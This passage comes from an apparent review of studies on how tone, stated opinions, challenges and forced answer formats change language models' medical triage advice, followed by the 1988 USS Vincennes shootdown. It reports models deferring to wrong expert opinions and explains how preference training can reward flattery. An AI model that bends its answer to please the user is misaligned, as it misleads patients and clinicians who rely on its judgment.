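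The stricter check described earlier has the opposite bias. Gourabathina and colleagues kept only cases where the physicians' majority stayed the same, which guaranteed that the physicians' accuracy would not fall. In that check, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average, and by 9.4 points on the visit question when the patient sounded uncertain. Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost the most accuracy. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, lost the least, but it had been the least accurate of the five models to begin with.

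In two of the published examples, the models' recommendations changed in opposite directions when the patient sounded uncertain. One patient with stomach pain had eaten "something somewhat spicy" for lunch. The uncertain version changed this to "something possibly spicy" and added a few other hedges, and all five models went from recommending no tests to recommending one. Another patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. The uncertain version mentioned "some difficulty swallowing" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect, and four of the five models no longer recommended a visit or a test. In each case, the physicians gave the same answers to both versions.

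The overall direction of the effect also differed between the two studies. In the 2025 study, the rewrites mostly led the models to recommend less care. In the 2026 study, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. The studies used different models and methods, with the 2026 models answering yes or no directly. Because the direction can differ, a hospital couldn't fix the problem by shifting every answer towards caution.

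It is not clear that a tool should ignore tone altogether, because the physicians did not. Their majority recommendation changed in 9% to 27% of the rewritten cases, depending on the decision and the type of tone. Some of these changes reflect ordinary disagreement, because different physicians read the two versions. Others may reflect good clinical judgment, since "some difficulty swallowing" does sound milder than "difficulty swallowing". A rewording test can show that a model changed its recommendation where most physicians did not. Where the physicians also changed theirs, a clinical argument is needed to determine who was right.

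### Frontier models from early 2026

All the models in those three studies were out of date by the autumn of 2026. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six newer ones, the latest from early 2026. They started from an earlier study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. In that study's exam-like prompt, the model was not allowed to ask questions and had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department now.

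The researchers varied the wording and the answer format separately in 60 of the study's cases. When a model answered freely, two other models turned its advice into a letter.

| Model | Original wording, free answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 83.3% | 74.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.3% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
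| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| All six | 80.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% |

When the models could answer freely in both conditions, the patient's wording lowered the six models' scores by about two percentage points on average. One case in a set of 60 is worth 1.7 points, so most of the differences for single models amount to a handful of cases. GPT-5.3 Instant had a larger drop of nine points, but it is very unlikely to have misunderstood the patient messages, because it got its best score on them when it had to reply with a letter.

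The form of the answer mattered more than the wording. For the four of the 60 cases that were clear emergencies, the models' advice was rated too slow in 17% of responses to the full exam-like prompt. With the patient's wording, the rate was 21% when the models answered with a single letter and 50% when they answered freely. All the free answers rated too slow had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no letter for same-day care, so the judging models classified it as "24 to 48 hours". Same-day care may still be too late for a bad asthma attack, but recommending it is a different mistake from telling the patient to wait until tomorrow.

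The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment on one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-text answers, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the lettered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were correct all 25 times in both formats. If a study changed the wording and the answer format together, an effect this large would obscure any effect of tone.

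These results suggest that plain patient language affects the 2026 models less than colourful language affected GPT-4o. They do not show that the newer models are unaffected by emotion, because the rewrites were meant to sound like an ordinary patient and the doctor discarded any that changed the urgency. The scoring was also fairly lenient, since either of two neighbouring letters counted as correct in 24 of the 60 cases.

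### Urgency cues in small open models

None of the tone studies was designed to test urgency. The rewriting instructions for *Sense and Sensitivity* even ruled out capital letters and the word "URGENT". The closest test, from 2025, used capitals and exclamation marks, which changed fewer answers than colourful language did.

In *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, Harada (2026) tested three models on 21 wordings of the same request. One wording was neutral, and the other 20 made small changes to features such as politeness, punctuation, brevity, urgency and appetite for risk. The models, Gemma 3 12B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and gpt-oss 20B, were small enough to run on a single workstation, which appeals to hospitals that want to keep patient data on site.

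In each of the six invented cases, the patient got worse over three stages. In one, pneumonia developed into sepsis. At every stage, the model divided its probability among ten diagnoses and, separately, among eight actions such as antibiotics, oxygen or a transfer to intensive care. Harada ran everything three times and compared each wording with the neutral one.

At the final stage, the top action differed from the one in the neutral version in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and its general instructions. Action probabilities shifted more than diagnosis probabilities for every combination of model and instructions. For gpt-oss with the ordinary instructions, the average Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.328 for actions and 0.157 for diagnoses.

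A change in the top action may mean less here than in the example of the ward and intensive care. A patient with sepsis may well need antibiotics, fluids and oxygen within the same hour, so a model that puts antibiotics first in one version and oxygen first in another may only have reordered things the doctor will do anyway. Harada did not score whether any answer was correct, so the study cannot separate a harmless reordering from a dangerous omission. Some of the 25% to 58% must also be chance, but the study does not report how often the top action changed when the neutral wording was repeated, so the size of that part is unknown.

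The differences also grew as the cases went on, so a single-message test would have missed most of them. With the ordinary instructions, Gemma's top action changed in 4% of comparisons at the first stage and 39% at the last. Each model's input included the earlier conversation, so a small difference at the start could affect every later response.

The most disruptive wording varied with the model and its instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the most disruptive wording was a request for brevity for DeepSeek-R1, phrasing the case as a handover between clinicians for Gemma, and an order to stick to the literal facts for gpt-oss. An urgency cue had the largest effect in only one of the nine combinations of model and instructions. A hospital that tested its tool only with urgent phrasing would probably have missed the wording that affected its model most.

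### An instruction to stay stable

Harada tried to get the model to ignore wording by giving it a general instruction meant to reduce variation in style and keep the model to the evidence.

| Model | Average distance, ordinary → stabilising | Top action changed at final stage, ordinary → stabilising |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.173 → 0.126 | 39% → 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.306 → 0.303 | 47% → 53% |
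| gpt-oss 20B | 0.243 → 0.234 | 58% → 53% |

The instruction helped Gemma, cutting its average distance by 27%. DeepSeek-R1's distance stayed almost the same, and its top action changed slightly more often than before.

With the stabilising instruction, gpt-oss improved slightly but gave more invalid answers. Harada required answers in a fixed, machine-readable format, and 40% of gpt-oss's final-stage answers broke that format with the instruction, up from 27%. Only pairs in which both answers were valid counted towards the distances, so gpt-oss's figures cover 489 of a possible 1,080 pairs, less than half.

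Gemma never broke the format, but the top action it named often didn't match the probabilities it gave for each action. At the final stage, the named action had the highest probability only about 40% of the time, and the stabilising instruction made almost no difference to this. A doctor would often have seen a different recommendation depending on whether the screen showed the named action or the one with the highest probability.

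### Time pressure combined with efficiency

An earlier experiment used a much stronger model and did score mistakes. *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* (Harada, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026 on 28 invented emergency cases written in Japanese. The instructions told the model to be a clinician who was either busy or had plenty of time, and who put either safety or efficiency first. The model worked through every case twice under each of the four combinations, for a total of 224 runs.

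Four of the cases were traps, in which an action that looks efficient is dangerous unless another step comes first. In the chest pain trap, the model must rule out a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, before recommending anti-clotting drugs.

| Instructions | Average number of tests proposed | Right diagnosis ranked first | Safety rule broken in trap cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, safety first | 3.38 | 56 of 56 | 0 of 8 |
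| Busy, efficiency first | 1.95 | 50 of 56 | 8 of 8 |
| Time to spare, safety first | 4.32 | 56 of 56 | 0 of 8 |
| Time to spare, efficiency first | 3.00 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 8 |

Time pressure cut the number of proposed tests by about one, whether the instructions put safety or efficiency first. This is not necessarily a fault, because waiting for a test can also do harm, as in the bus crash example. Time pressure did not make the model recommend discharge more often. It did so in 8 runs under each of the safety-first instructions and in 10 under each of the efficiency-first ones.

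Hurry doesn't justify the broken safety rules, though, because those drugs are unsafe for a patient with a torn aorta however little time there is. The model broke the rules only when its instructions combined being busy with aiming for efficiency, but under those instructions it broke them in every trap run. An overall accuracy score would have given little warning, since the model still ranked the right diagnosis first in 89% of runs under those instructions and included it in its top five in all 224.

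The efficiency goal also made the advice to departing patients vaguer, with or without time pressure. Harada rated how specific the advice was on points such as which symptoms should bring the patient back and how soon. The ratings averaged 4.5 out of 5 with safety first and 2.6 with efficiency first. Harada was the only rater.

Eight failures out of eight is a striking result, but it comes from only four cases that the model saw twice each. The instructions may also have differed in more than time and goal. Harada's summary of them includes "be concise and consider discharge when reasonable" only for the busy, efficient clinician. A model told to be brief might leave out the scan that should come before the drug. To find out how much of the effect came from hurry, someone would have to rerun the trap cases with the same request for brevity in all four versions.

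The pressure in this experiment also came from standing instructions, which a hospital or developer would normally write, not from the user's message. Harada did not test what happens when a doctor types that there are two minutes left. The two sources could plausibly combine. A hospital that wants to save money might tell its tool to be efficient and find no problems in ordinary testing, since the relaxed and efficient version broke none of the safety rules. A hurried doctor might then add the time pressure.

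## When the user suggests the answer or pushes back

The rewording tests were meant to change only how a patient or doctor phrased the facts. Many real requests also include what the user already thinks. A doctor may write that a senior colleague has ruled out a heart attack, or type "are you sure?" after an unwelcome reply. The tool's response is harder to judge in these cases than after a change of tone, because an opinion can contain information. A good tool would consider the opinion of a consultant who had just examined the patient, without agreeing with whatever anyone typed.

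### A wrong opinion from another doctor

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, added wrong opinions to medical exam questions. They used 1,273 questions from MedQA, the exam set that also appeared in the Oxford trial, and a harder set from an education site called Medbullets. Each prompt claimed that other physicians had doubts about the option that was in fact correct. The researchers varied three features of the prompt, which gave eight versions of every question:

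- The physicians had "ruled out" the answer, or had merely "considered that the answer might not be" it.
- They were novices or experts.
- The model's role was "medical assistant AI" or "medical expert AI".

Firmness mattered most, with firm opinions causing more errors than hedged ones. Opinions from experts also caused more errors than those from novices. The "expert" role gave the proprietary models some protection but made little difference to the open ones. All the effects were larger on the harder questions.

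| Model | Effect of the wrong opinion | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Largest of the eight | Firm wording |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Second largest | Firm wording and claimed expertise |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Smaller than for Sonnet | Firm wording and claimed expertise |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Larger than for Flash | Firm wording |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Smaller than for Pro | Firm wording |
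| Llama 3 8B | Minimal, with occasional gains | Claimed expertise |
| Llama 3 Med42 8B (medical) | Small | Firm wording, with less effect of expertise than in Llama 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Small, with occasional gains | Little effect of either |

The small open models look more robust than they probably are. They started out less accurate, so they had fewer right answers to lose, and some of their right answers came with muddled reasoning. In one published example, the question asks which drug is *not* the likely cause of a man's symptoms, and the correct answer is bromocriptine. The prompt said that expert physicians had ruled out bromocriptine. Llama 3 chose it, then explained that the experts had ruled it out and that it needed to find another option. The example is also flawed because a doctor who rules out bromocriptine as the cause is right, so on questions phrased in the negative, the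 supposed misinformation could point to the correct answer.

A larger problem is that each prompt, after stating the opinion, told the model to "choose the correct answer accordingly". A model could reasonably interpret that as an instruction to rule out the same option as the opinion did, so some of the errors may come from following the prompt rather than from a tendency to agree with people. The study's supplement also labels the firm wording "hedged" and the hedged wording "definitive". The main text's examples match its own labels, so the mistake is probably only in the supplement. But if the analysis used the supplement's labels, the finding about firmness would be backwards.

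In a second experiment, Lim and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from each question. On MedQA, accuracy fell most without the physical examination or the laboratory results, while the patient's age, sex and occupation mattered little. On Medbullets, the history of the complaint mattered most, followed by age, sex and occupation. The proprietary models lost more accuracy than the open ones when key findings were missing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a lot without the laboratory data. The models had to pick an option every time, before giving any explanation, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice that information was missing and ask for it.

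### How training can reward agreement

Lim and colleagues suspect that the models' deference comes from preference training, which developers use to make a model's replies more useful and pleasant. A common version has three steps:

1. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those picks by giving every reply a score.
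3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The person in the first step often can't check a medical claim. A reply that agrees with them is pleasant to read and looks right, so they may sometimes choose it over a better one.

A small bias at that point can grow. Suppose that when two replies are otherwise equally good, people pick the agreeable one 55% of the time. Reward models usually treat the probability of picking reply A over reply B as

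P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A probability of 55% corresponds to a difference in score of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. In the third step, the ideal outcome under the usual penalty is to multiply the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.20/β), where β sets how strong the penalty is. If β is 0.1, the odds go up about 7.4 times. A model that used to agree with a mistaken user 20% of the time, at odds of 1 to 4, would now agree about 65% of the time.

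Those numbers are invented, and real training doesn't reach the ideal outcome exactly. Raters who know the medicine would also work against flattery by marking down replies that endorse a mistake. But the arithmetic shows that training can produce a flattering model even if nobody wants one. Direct preference optimisation, another method that Lim and colleagues mention, is designed to achieve the same result without a separate reward model.

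Their evidence for this cause is indirect. They propose that the open models were harder to sway because their developers had done less preference training, but all the open models were also small, with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Within both the Claude and the Gemini pairs, the more capable model was swayed more, and it is not obvious that the developer had given it more preference training. A more capable model may simply be better at detecting and following hints. However, *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) found that biased statements from simulated patients did the most damage to the less capable of its six models. Testing the same model before and after preference training, with the same wrong opinions, would provide much better evidence than comparing models from different companies.

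### How far an opinion should move the estimate

The main alternative explanation is that the models were responding reasonably to expert opinion. Expert physicians are usually right, so a good adviser who hears that several of them have ruled out a diagnosis should become less confident in it. Some loss of accuracy is then expected when the physicians are wrong, as they were in this test.

Bayes' rule gives the right amount of listening. Take the invented hospital tool again, which gives "ward" 0.46, "intensive care" 0.38 and "discharge" 0.16. A specialist now types, "I think this is intensive care." Suppose that specialists name the right option 70% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 15% of the time. The tool should multiply each of its probabilities by the chance that the specialist would say "intensive care" if that option were the right one:

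- Ward: 0.46 × 0.15 = 0.069
- Intensive care: 0.38 × 0.70 = 0.266
- Discharge: 0.16 × 0.15 = 0.024

These add up to 0.359, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. The table compares the result with two other cases. In one, the opinion comes from a novice who is right 40% of the time. In the other, the specialist gives the same opinion about a patient for whom the tool had a clear answer.

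| Situation | Ward | Intensive care | Discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close case, no opinion | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Close case, specialist says "intensive care" | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Close case, novice says "intensive care" | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Clear case, no opinion | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Clear case, specialist says "intensive care" | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

In the close case, the tool should change its recommendation in response to the specialist's opinion, and the new figure is above the 0.70 threshold for an ordinary shift. The novice's opinion puts intensive care slightly ahead, but only at 0.45, so the tool should still ask for another test. In the clear case, the tool should keep recommending the ward but lower its confidence.

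The calculation assumes that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. A specialist who has read only the notes given to the tool is partly repeating evidence already counted, so their opinion should shift the tool's estimate less. A specialist who has seen the patient in person may have noticed something that isn't in the notes, and the tool should prompt them for it.

Most of Lim and colleagues' findings are compatible with this kind of weighing, since a good adviser would also give more weight to experts than to novices, and more to a firm statement than to a hedged one. Their result for the model's role fits less well, because the proprietary models deferred more when called an "assistant", even though that label doesn't make the physicians any more likely to be right. This is the study's best sign of excess deference, although the role might also have led the models to interpret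 "accordingly" more literally.

The study can't show whether the models deferred too much overall, because the opinions were always wrong. Giving them any weight would have lowered accuracy. *Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a cleaner hint, a plain comment such as "I am confident the answer is A" with no order to act on it, but this hint also always points to a wrong option.

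To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to mix right and wrong opinions in known proportions, tell the model those proportions, and record its probabilities before and after it sees each opinion. From the change, they could calculate how reliable a doctor would have to be to justify it. Suppose the hospital tool had been told that its specialists were right 70% of the time but moved to 0.06 for the ward, 0.92 for intensive care and 0.02 for discharge. Those probabilities would be correct for a doctor who is right about 90% of the time, so the tool would be deferring too much. Researchers could also attribute the same opinion, with the same track record, sometimes to the user and sometimes to an absent colleague. A model that only weighs evidence should move equally far in both cases, so if it moves further for the user, it is adjusting its answer to agree with the person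 it is talking to.

### "Are you sure?"

A challenge with no reason attached is usually very weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a doctor asks "are you sure?" after 30% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If an answer had a 0.80 probability of being right, the question should lower that to about 0.73. The model should check its work and keep the answer unless it finds a mistake.

Repeating a challenge adds almost no evidence, because a doctor who was doubtful the first time is likely to be just as doubtful the second. If a model treated each repetition as new evidence, its confidence would fall to 0.44 after four challenges, and it would abandon an answer that is still probably right. In a real consultation, the user might then take the change as confirmation that the doubt was justified.

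Some of the answers a model changes under challenge are corrections, so the number of changes alone doesn't show a fault. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If a challenge turns 16 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, accuracy drops to 68%. If it turns 2 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, accuracy rises to 86%. As in a rewording test, researchers also need a baseline for how often answers change by chance.

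Lim and colleagues sent only single messages, so their results don't cover this kind of repeated pressure. The *Patient Cognitive Bias* study comes closer because it used whole consultations. Its simulated patients had their own biases, and diagnostic accuracy fell substantially across the six models. The size of the effect with real patients is uncertain because simulated patients predicted real ones badly in the Oxford trial.

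Models can also fail to change an answer when they should. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models did not revise their decisions when given contradictory evidence. A model could have both faults, changing its answer when a user merely asks "are you sure?" but keeping it when a new blood result contradicts it. Training it to resist users more strongly might fix the first fault and worsen the second.

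A model's stated confidence is often too crude to reflect pressure from the user. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, researchers asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in each recommendation. Of the 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", as were the ratings for all 23 emergencies whose urgency the chatbots underestimated. A rating that is nearly always "high" doesn't help users pick out the wrong answers.

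### A friend who says it's nothing

Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York, tested a milder kind of pressure in the study whose cases Fraile Navarro and colleagues later reran. Between 9 and 11 January 2026, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, they gave the tool 30 clinical scenarios. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added test results and examination findings. ChatGPT Health was then running on a version of GPT-5 mini.

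The AI answered each of the 60 cases 16 times, once for each combination of the patient's race and sex, an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and a comment from someone else. The comment was either false reassurance, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", or a false alarm. This produced 960 responses.

The physicians who set the answers had agreed on a single right level of urgency for half the cases. The other half were borderline, and the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. In the borderline cases, the comment raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The reported odds ratio is 11.7, from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, while the raw figures give about 4.5. The comment had no significant effect in the cases with one right answer.

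The paper's abstract presents this as a result about family and friends who play symptoms down, with most changes going towards less urgent care. Only 21 of the 40 changes went in that direction, and the 40 include eight that happened with no comment at all. Of the 32 recommendations that changed alongside a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. This is roughly how the hospital tool should behave in the Bayesian example, where a weak opinion can change the recommendation in a close case but not in a clear one. A friend's view may deserve even less weight than the tool gave it, but the experiment provides little evidence of dangerous deference.

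The study's best-known figure, which has little to do with friends, is that ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%). All 64 came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and none of those 128 responses understated the urgency. Pooling the two sets would give an error rate of 17%. The 52% figure therefore applies to two conditions that become dangerous as they progress, and is a poor estimate for emergencies in general.

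The result is still bad for asthma and ketoacidosis. In one asthma response, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, then played it down because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". All five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version with laboratory results, some of which the tool described as reassuring.

For a patient with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the request contained only the patient's account, but in none of another 16 when it also included normal blood tests. Normal blood tests are not evidence that a suicidal person is safe. Across the wider set of suicide cases, the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had.

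### A demand for one answer

OpenAI objected to how the Mount Sinai team asked its questions. Brianna Bower, a spokesperson, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". In Medical Economics, the company said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not to give a triage recommendation from a single prompt. It added that only a limited number of people had access so far. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) had reported that about 40 million people used the tool daily, but KIOS gives a similar figure for everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

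The description of the test is accurate. The prompt required one of four levels, and Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that this left no room for advice that covers several possibilities, such as seeking care at once if the breathing gets worse. They argue that real use would be no safer, because their cases were tidy and complete, while real patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

The Oxford trial supports what the researchers say about patients, but the asthma rerun described earlier supports OpenAI's complaint about the format, since GPT-5.2 did far worse on that case when it had to choose a letter. The format can't be the whole explanation, because two Claude models got the case right in both formats. Having people play the patient from the asthma case in full conversations with ChatGPT Health would settle much of the dispute.

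Forcing a choice is harmful because it removes the option to abstain. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.60 to "I can't tell from this", 0.22 to the ward and 0.18 to intensive care. If the user replies, "You have to pick one," the first option is removed, the other two scale up to 0.55 and 0.45, and the model answers, "Ward." The user's reply added no information about the patient, but it replaced a useful warning with a nearly even guess.

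An answer given under such a demand can still be useful. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact*, models that could no longer answer "Unknown" were right about 66% of the time, which is better than chance. In the invented hospital, a 66% chance of being right falls just short of the threshold on an ordinary shift but is well above it after the bus crash. A doctor who can't wait is entitled to press for a best guess. The tool should then give one and repeat that it first declined, and why.

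Models seldom decline to answer, perhaps partly because developers grade them in ways that reward guessing. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* evaluated 150 responses from each newer model to patients' questions about breathing problems, 50 of them high-risk.

| Model | No explicit recommendation (of 150) | Advice not urgent enough (of 50 high-risk) |
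|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 6 | 11 |

These error rates, from 8% to 22%, are well below Mount Sinai's 52%, but the cases were different, so the gap isn't evidence of progress. The model that most often gave no recommendation also most often gave advice that was too slow, which suggests that it wasn't withholding recommendations in the right cases.

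### Questions that assume an answer

Users can press for an answer without demanding one or stating an opinion. The question "Which supplements are best for overall health?" assumes that some supplements are worth taking. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues used it as a prompt in an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, in February 2025 the team asked each of five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, worded to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice.

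They rated an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a member of the public towards useless treatment or harm. Half of the 250 answers met that description, and 49 (19.6%) were highly problematic. Of those 49, 40 were replies to open questions, which typically asked for a list. The other nine were replies to closed questions, which usually had one correct answer that matched the scientific consensus.

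This seems to conflict with the Oxford trial, where closed questions constrained the chatbots and made some conversations worse. The difference is probably due to who chose the questions. "Does 5G cause cancer?" is a closed question that contains everything a model needs to answer it, but a patient who asks whether a pain could be stress leaves out other explanations without knowing what they are. The audit gives no reason to think that patients should ask more yes-or-no questions about their symptoms.

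A model can object to a premise and still go along with it. HealthDay (2026) describes chatbots that were asked for alternatives to chemotherapy and replied that these were unproven, then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. Some replies pointed to clinics that sold them. Meta AI refused two of the 250 questions, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternative cancer treatments, and the other chatbots refused none.

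Four of the five systems were at most about six months old when the team tested them. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists these as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2. The fifth, ChatGPT 3.5, dated from November 2022. The researchers acknowledge that their adversarial wording may have overstated how common bad answers are. HealthDay reports that Tiller defends the wording on the grounds that many people ask exactly these questions, and that someone who believes in raw milk will search in words already "primed" by that belief.

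He is probably right about how people search, but the audit didn't measure the effect of the priming. The open and closed questions also differed in subject and difficulty, and the loaded questions had no neutral versions for comparison. A proper test would ask the same chatbot "Is raw milk safe to drink?" and "What are the benefits of raw milk?", then check whether both replies mention the risk of infection, since the people who most need that warning are likely to ask the second question.

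## Operators using decision support under time pressure

The rewording tests conveyed urgency with a few added words, but an operator who has minutes to decide whether to fire a missile is under real stress. That stress can affect which data they look at, what they ask for and whether they notice a wrong answer. One of the most detailed records of this comes from 1988 and does not involve a language model.

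### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The plane was an Airbus A300 climbing away from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that linked a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis showed operators the course, speed, altitude and transponder code of each aircraft it tracked. It did not identify the type of aircraft, so it left more of the judgement to people than many newer systems do.

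The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The two differed on almost every detail that made the plane look dangerous.

| Distance from the ship | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 34 nautical miles | 6,160 feet, civilian transponder code | A military code that Iranian F-14s used |
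| 25 to 20 nautical miles | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, still climbing at 20 | Altitude starting to fall |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| Just before firing | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

The right-hand column relies heavily on memory, which may have added errors. One operator remembered the plane at 7,800 feet before the launch, but that altitude appears in the data only after the missiles hit, when the wreck was falling. Still, faulty memory can't explain all the errors, because witnesses agreed that the captain heard reports of a descent before he fired.

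When the airliner took off, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at close range. A gun jammed, and the captain, William Rogers, ordered a hard turn at 30 knots to bring another gun to bear, which made the ship heel sharply. Only seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Rogers knew about the approaching plane for roughly the last four minutes, and he was paying attention mostly to the gunboats.

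The F-14 label probably began with a query that picked up the wrong aircraft. To read a plane's transponder code, an operator had to set the equipment to receive replies from a particular distance, and the setting did not follow the plane automatically. This operator had set it to the area around Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and the equipment may have picked up a military aircraft there after the airliner had left. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far. The military code appeared only briefly, but the operator announced a possible F-14 to the room, and the label remained in use.

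One officer stood up and said that the plane might be a commercial flight. Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a sailor also checked the airline schedule but failed to find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone, and the plane had left 27 minutes late.

The record of button presses, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory, is the clearest evidence of difficulty at the consoles. In the last minute or so, Aegis prompted the officer coordinating air defence to select a weapon. He pressed "engage" or "assign" five times, getting the same prompt each time, before he pressed the button for the missile. Stress may have caused this, but so may inexperience, since he had qualified only through on-the-job training.

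### A query about track 4474

The investigation also found that the number identifying the airliner changed during the flight, and that another aircraft then received the old number. Ships in the area shared their radar contacts over a data link, and each contact had a track number. The sequence went like this:

1. The Vincennes reported the airliner as track 4474.
2. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, reported the same plane as track 4131. The computers on the Vincennes recognised that the two were one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474.
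3. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and sent out 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft, more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman.
4. Within the next minute or so, an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft under that number was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots.

According to Cox, then the director of the Navy's history office, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. That answer described the friendly aircraft, which was on its way down to its carrier, not the airliner.

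If that is right, the wording of the question stayed the same while the aircraft it referred to changed, which is the reverse of the fault a rewording test looks for. Rogers would have had no reason to rephrase a question that had been correct a few minutes earlier, and nothing in the reply showed that it was about a different plane.

The remembered speeds support Cox's version. Two crew members recalled the approaching plane flying at 445 and 450 knots, close to the friendly aircraft's 448 and well above the airliner's 380. The altitudes fit less well. The friendly aircraft was between 11,000 and 12,000 feet when the operator selected it, so looking at its data for five seconds would not have produced a figure of 7,800 feet. The tapes show that someone selected the track, but not why or what that person then said.

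The senior officers who reviewed the investigation in 1988 viewed the altitude error differently. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, focused on the petty officer who kept calling out a falling altitude whenever the internal voice circuit was free. Crist concluded that this man could not have been reading his own screen, which would have shown the altitude rising. He thought the most reasonable explanation was "scenario fulfilment", suggested by medical experts, in which a person who is already sure that an attack is under way may reject or misread evidence that doesn't fit. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the altitude error the most puzzling of all and said the investigation had been unable to reconcile it with the data.

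Rogers argued that the track number was to blame. The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655* quotes the abstract of a 1992 thesis whose quantitative analysis supported his argument, including his claims that the number was reused and that another aircraft was present. The reuse of track number 4474 is therefore documented, but the conversation that Cox describes remains disputed.

The two explanations are compatible. The wrong aircraft's data could have started the belief in a descent, and stress could have stopped people from checking it. The correct figures were available. When the plane was 20 miles away, a crew member warned it by radio and correctly read out its speed as 360 knots and its altitude as 10,000 feet. Even the last warning, broadcast as the missiles were being announced in the background, included the correct speed of 385 knots.

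### Why nobody checked

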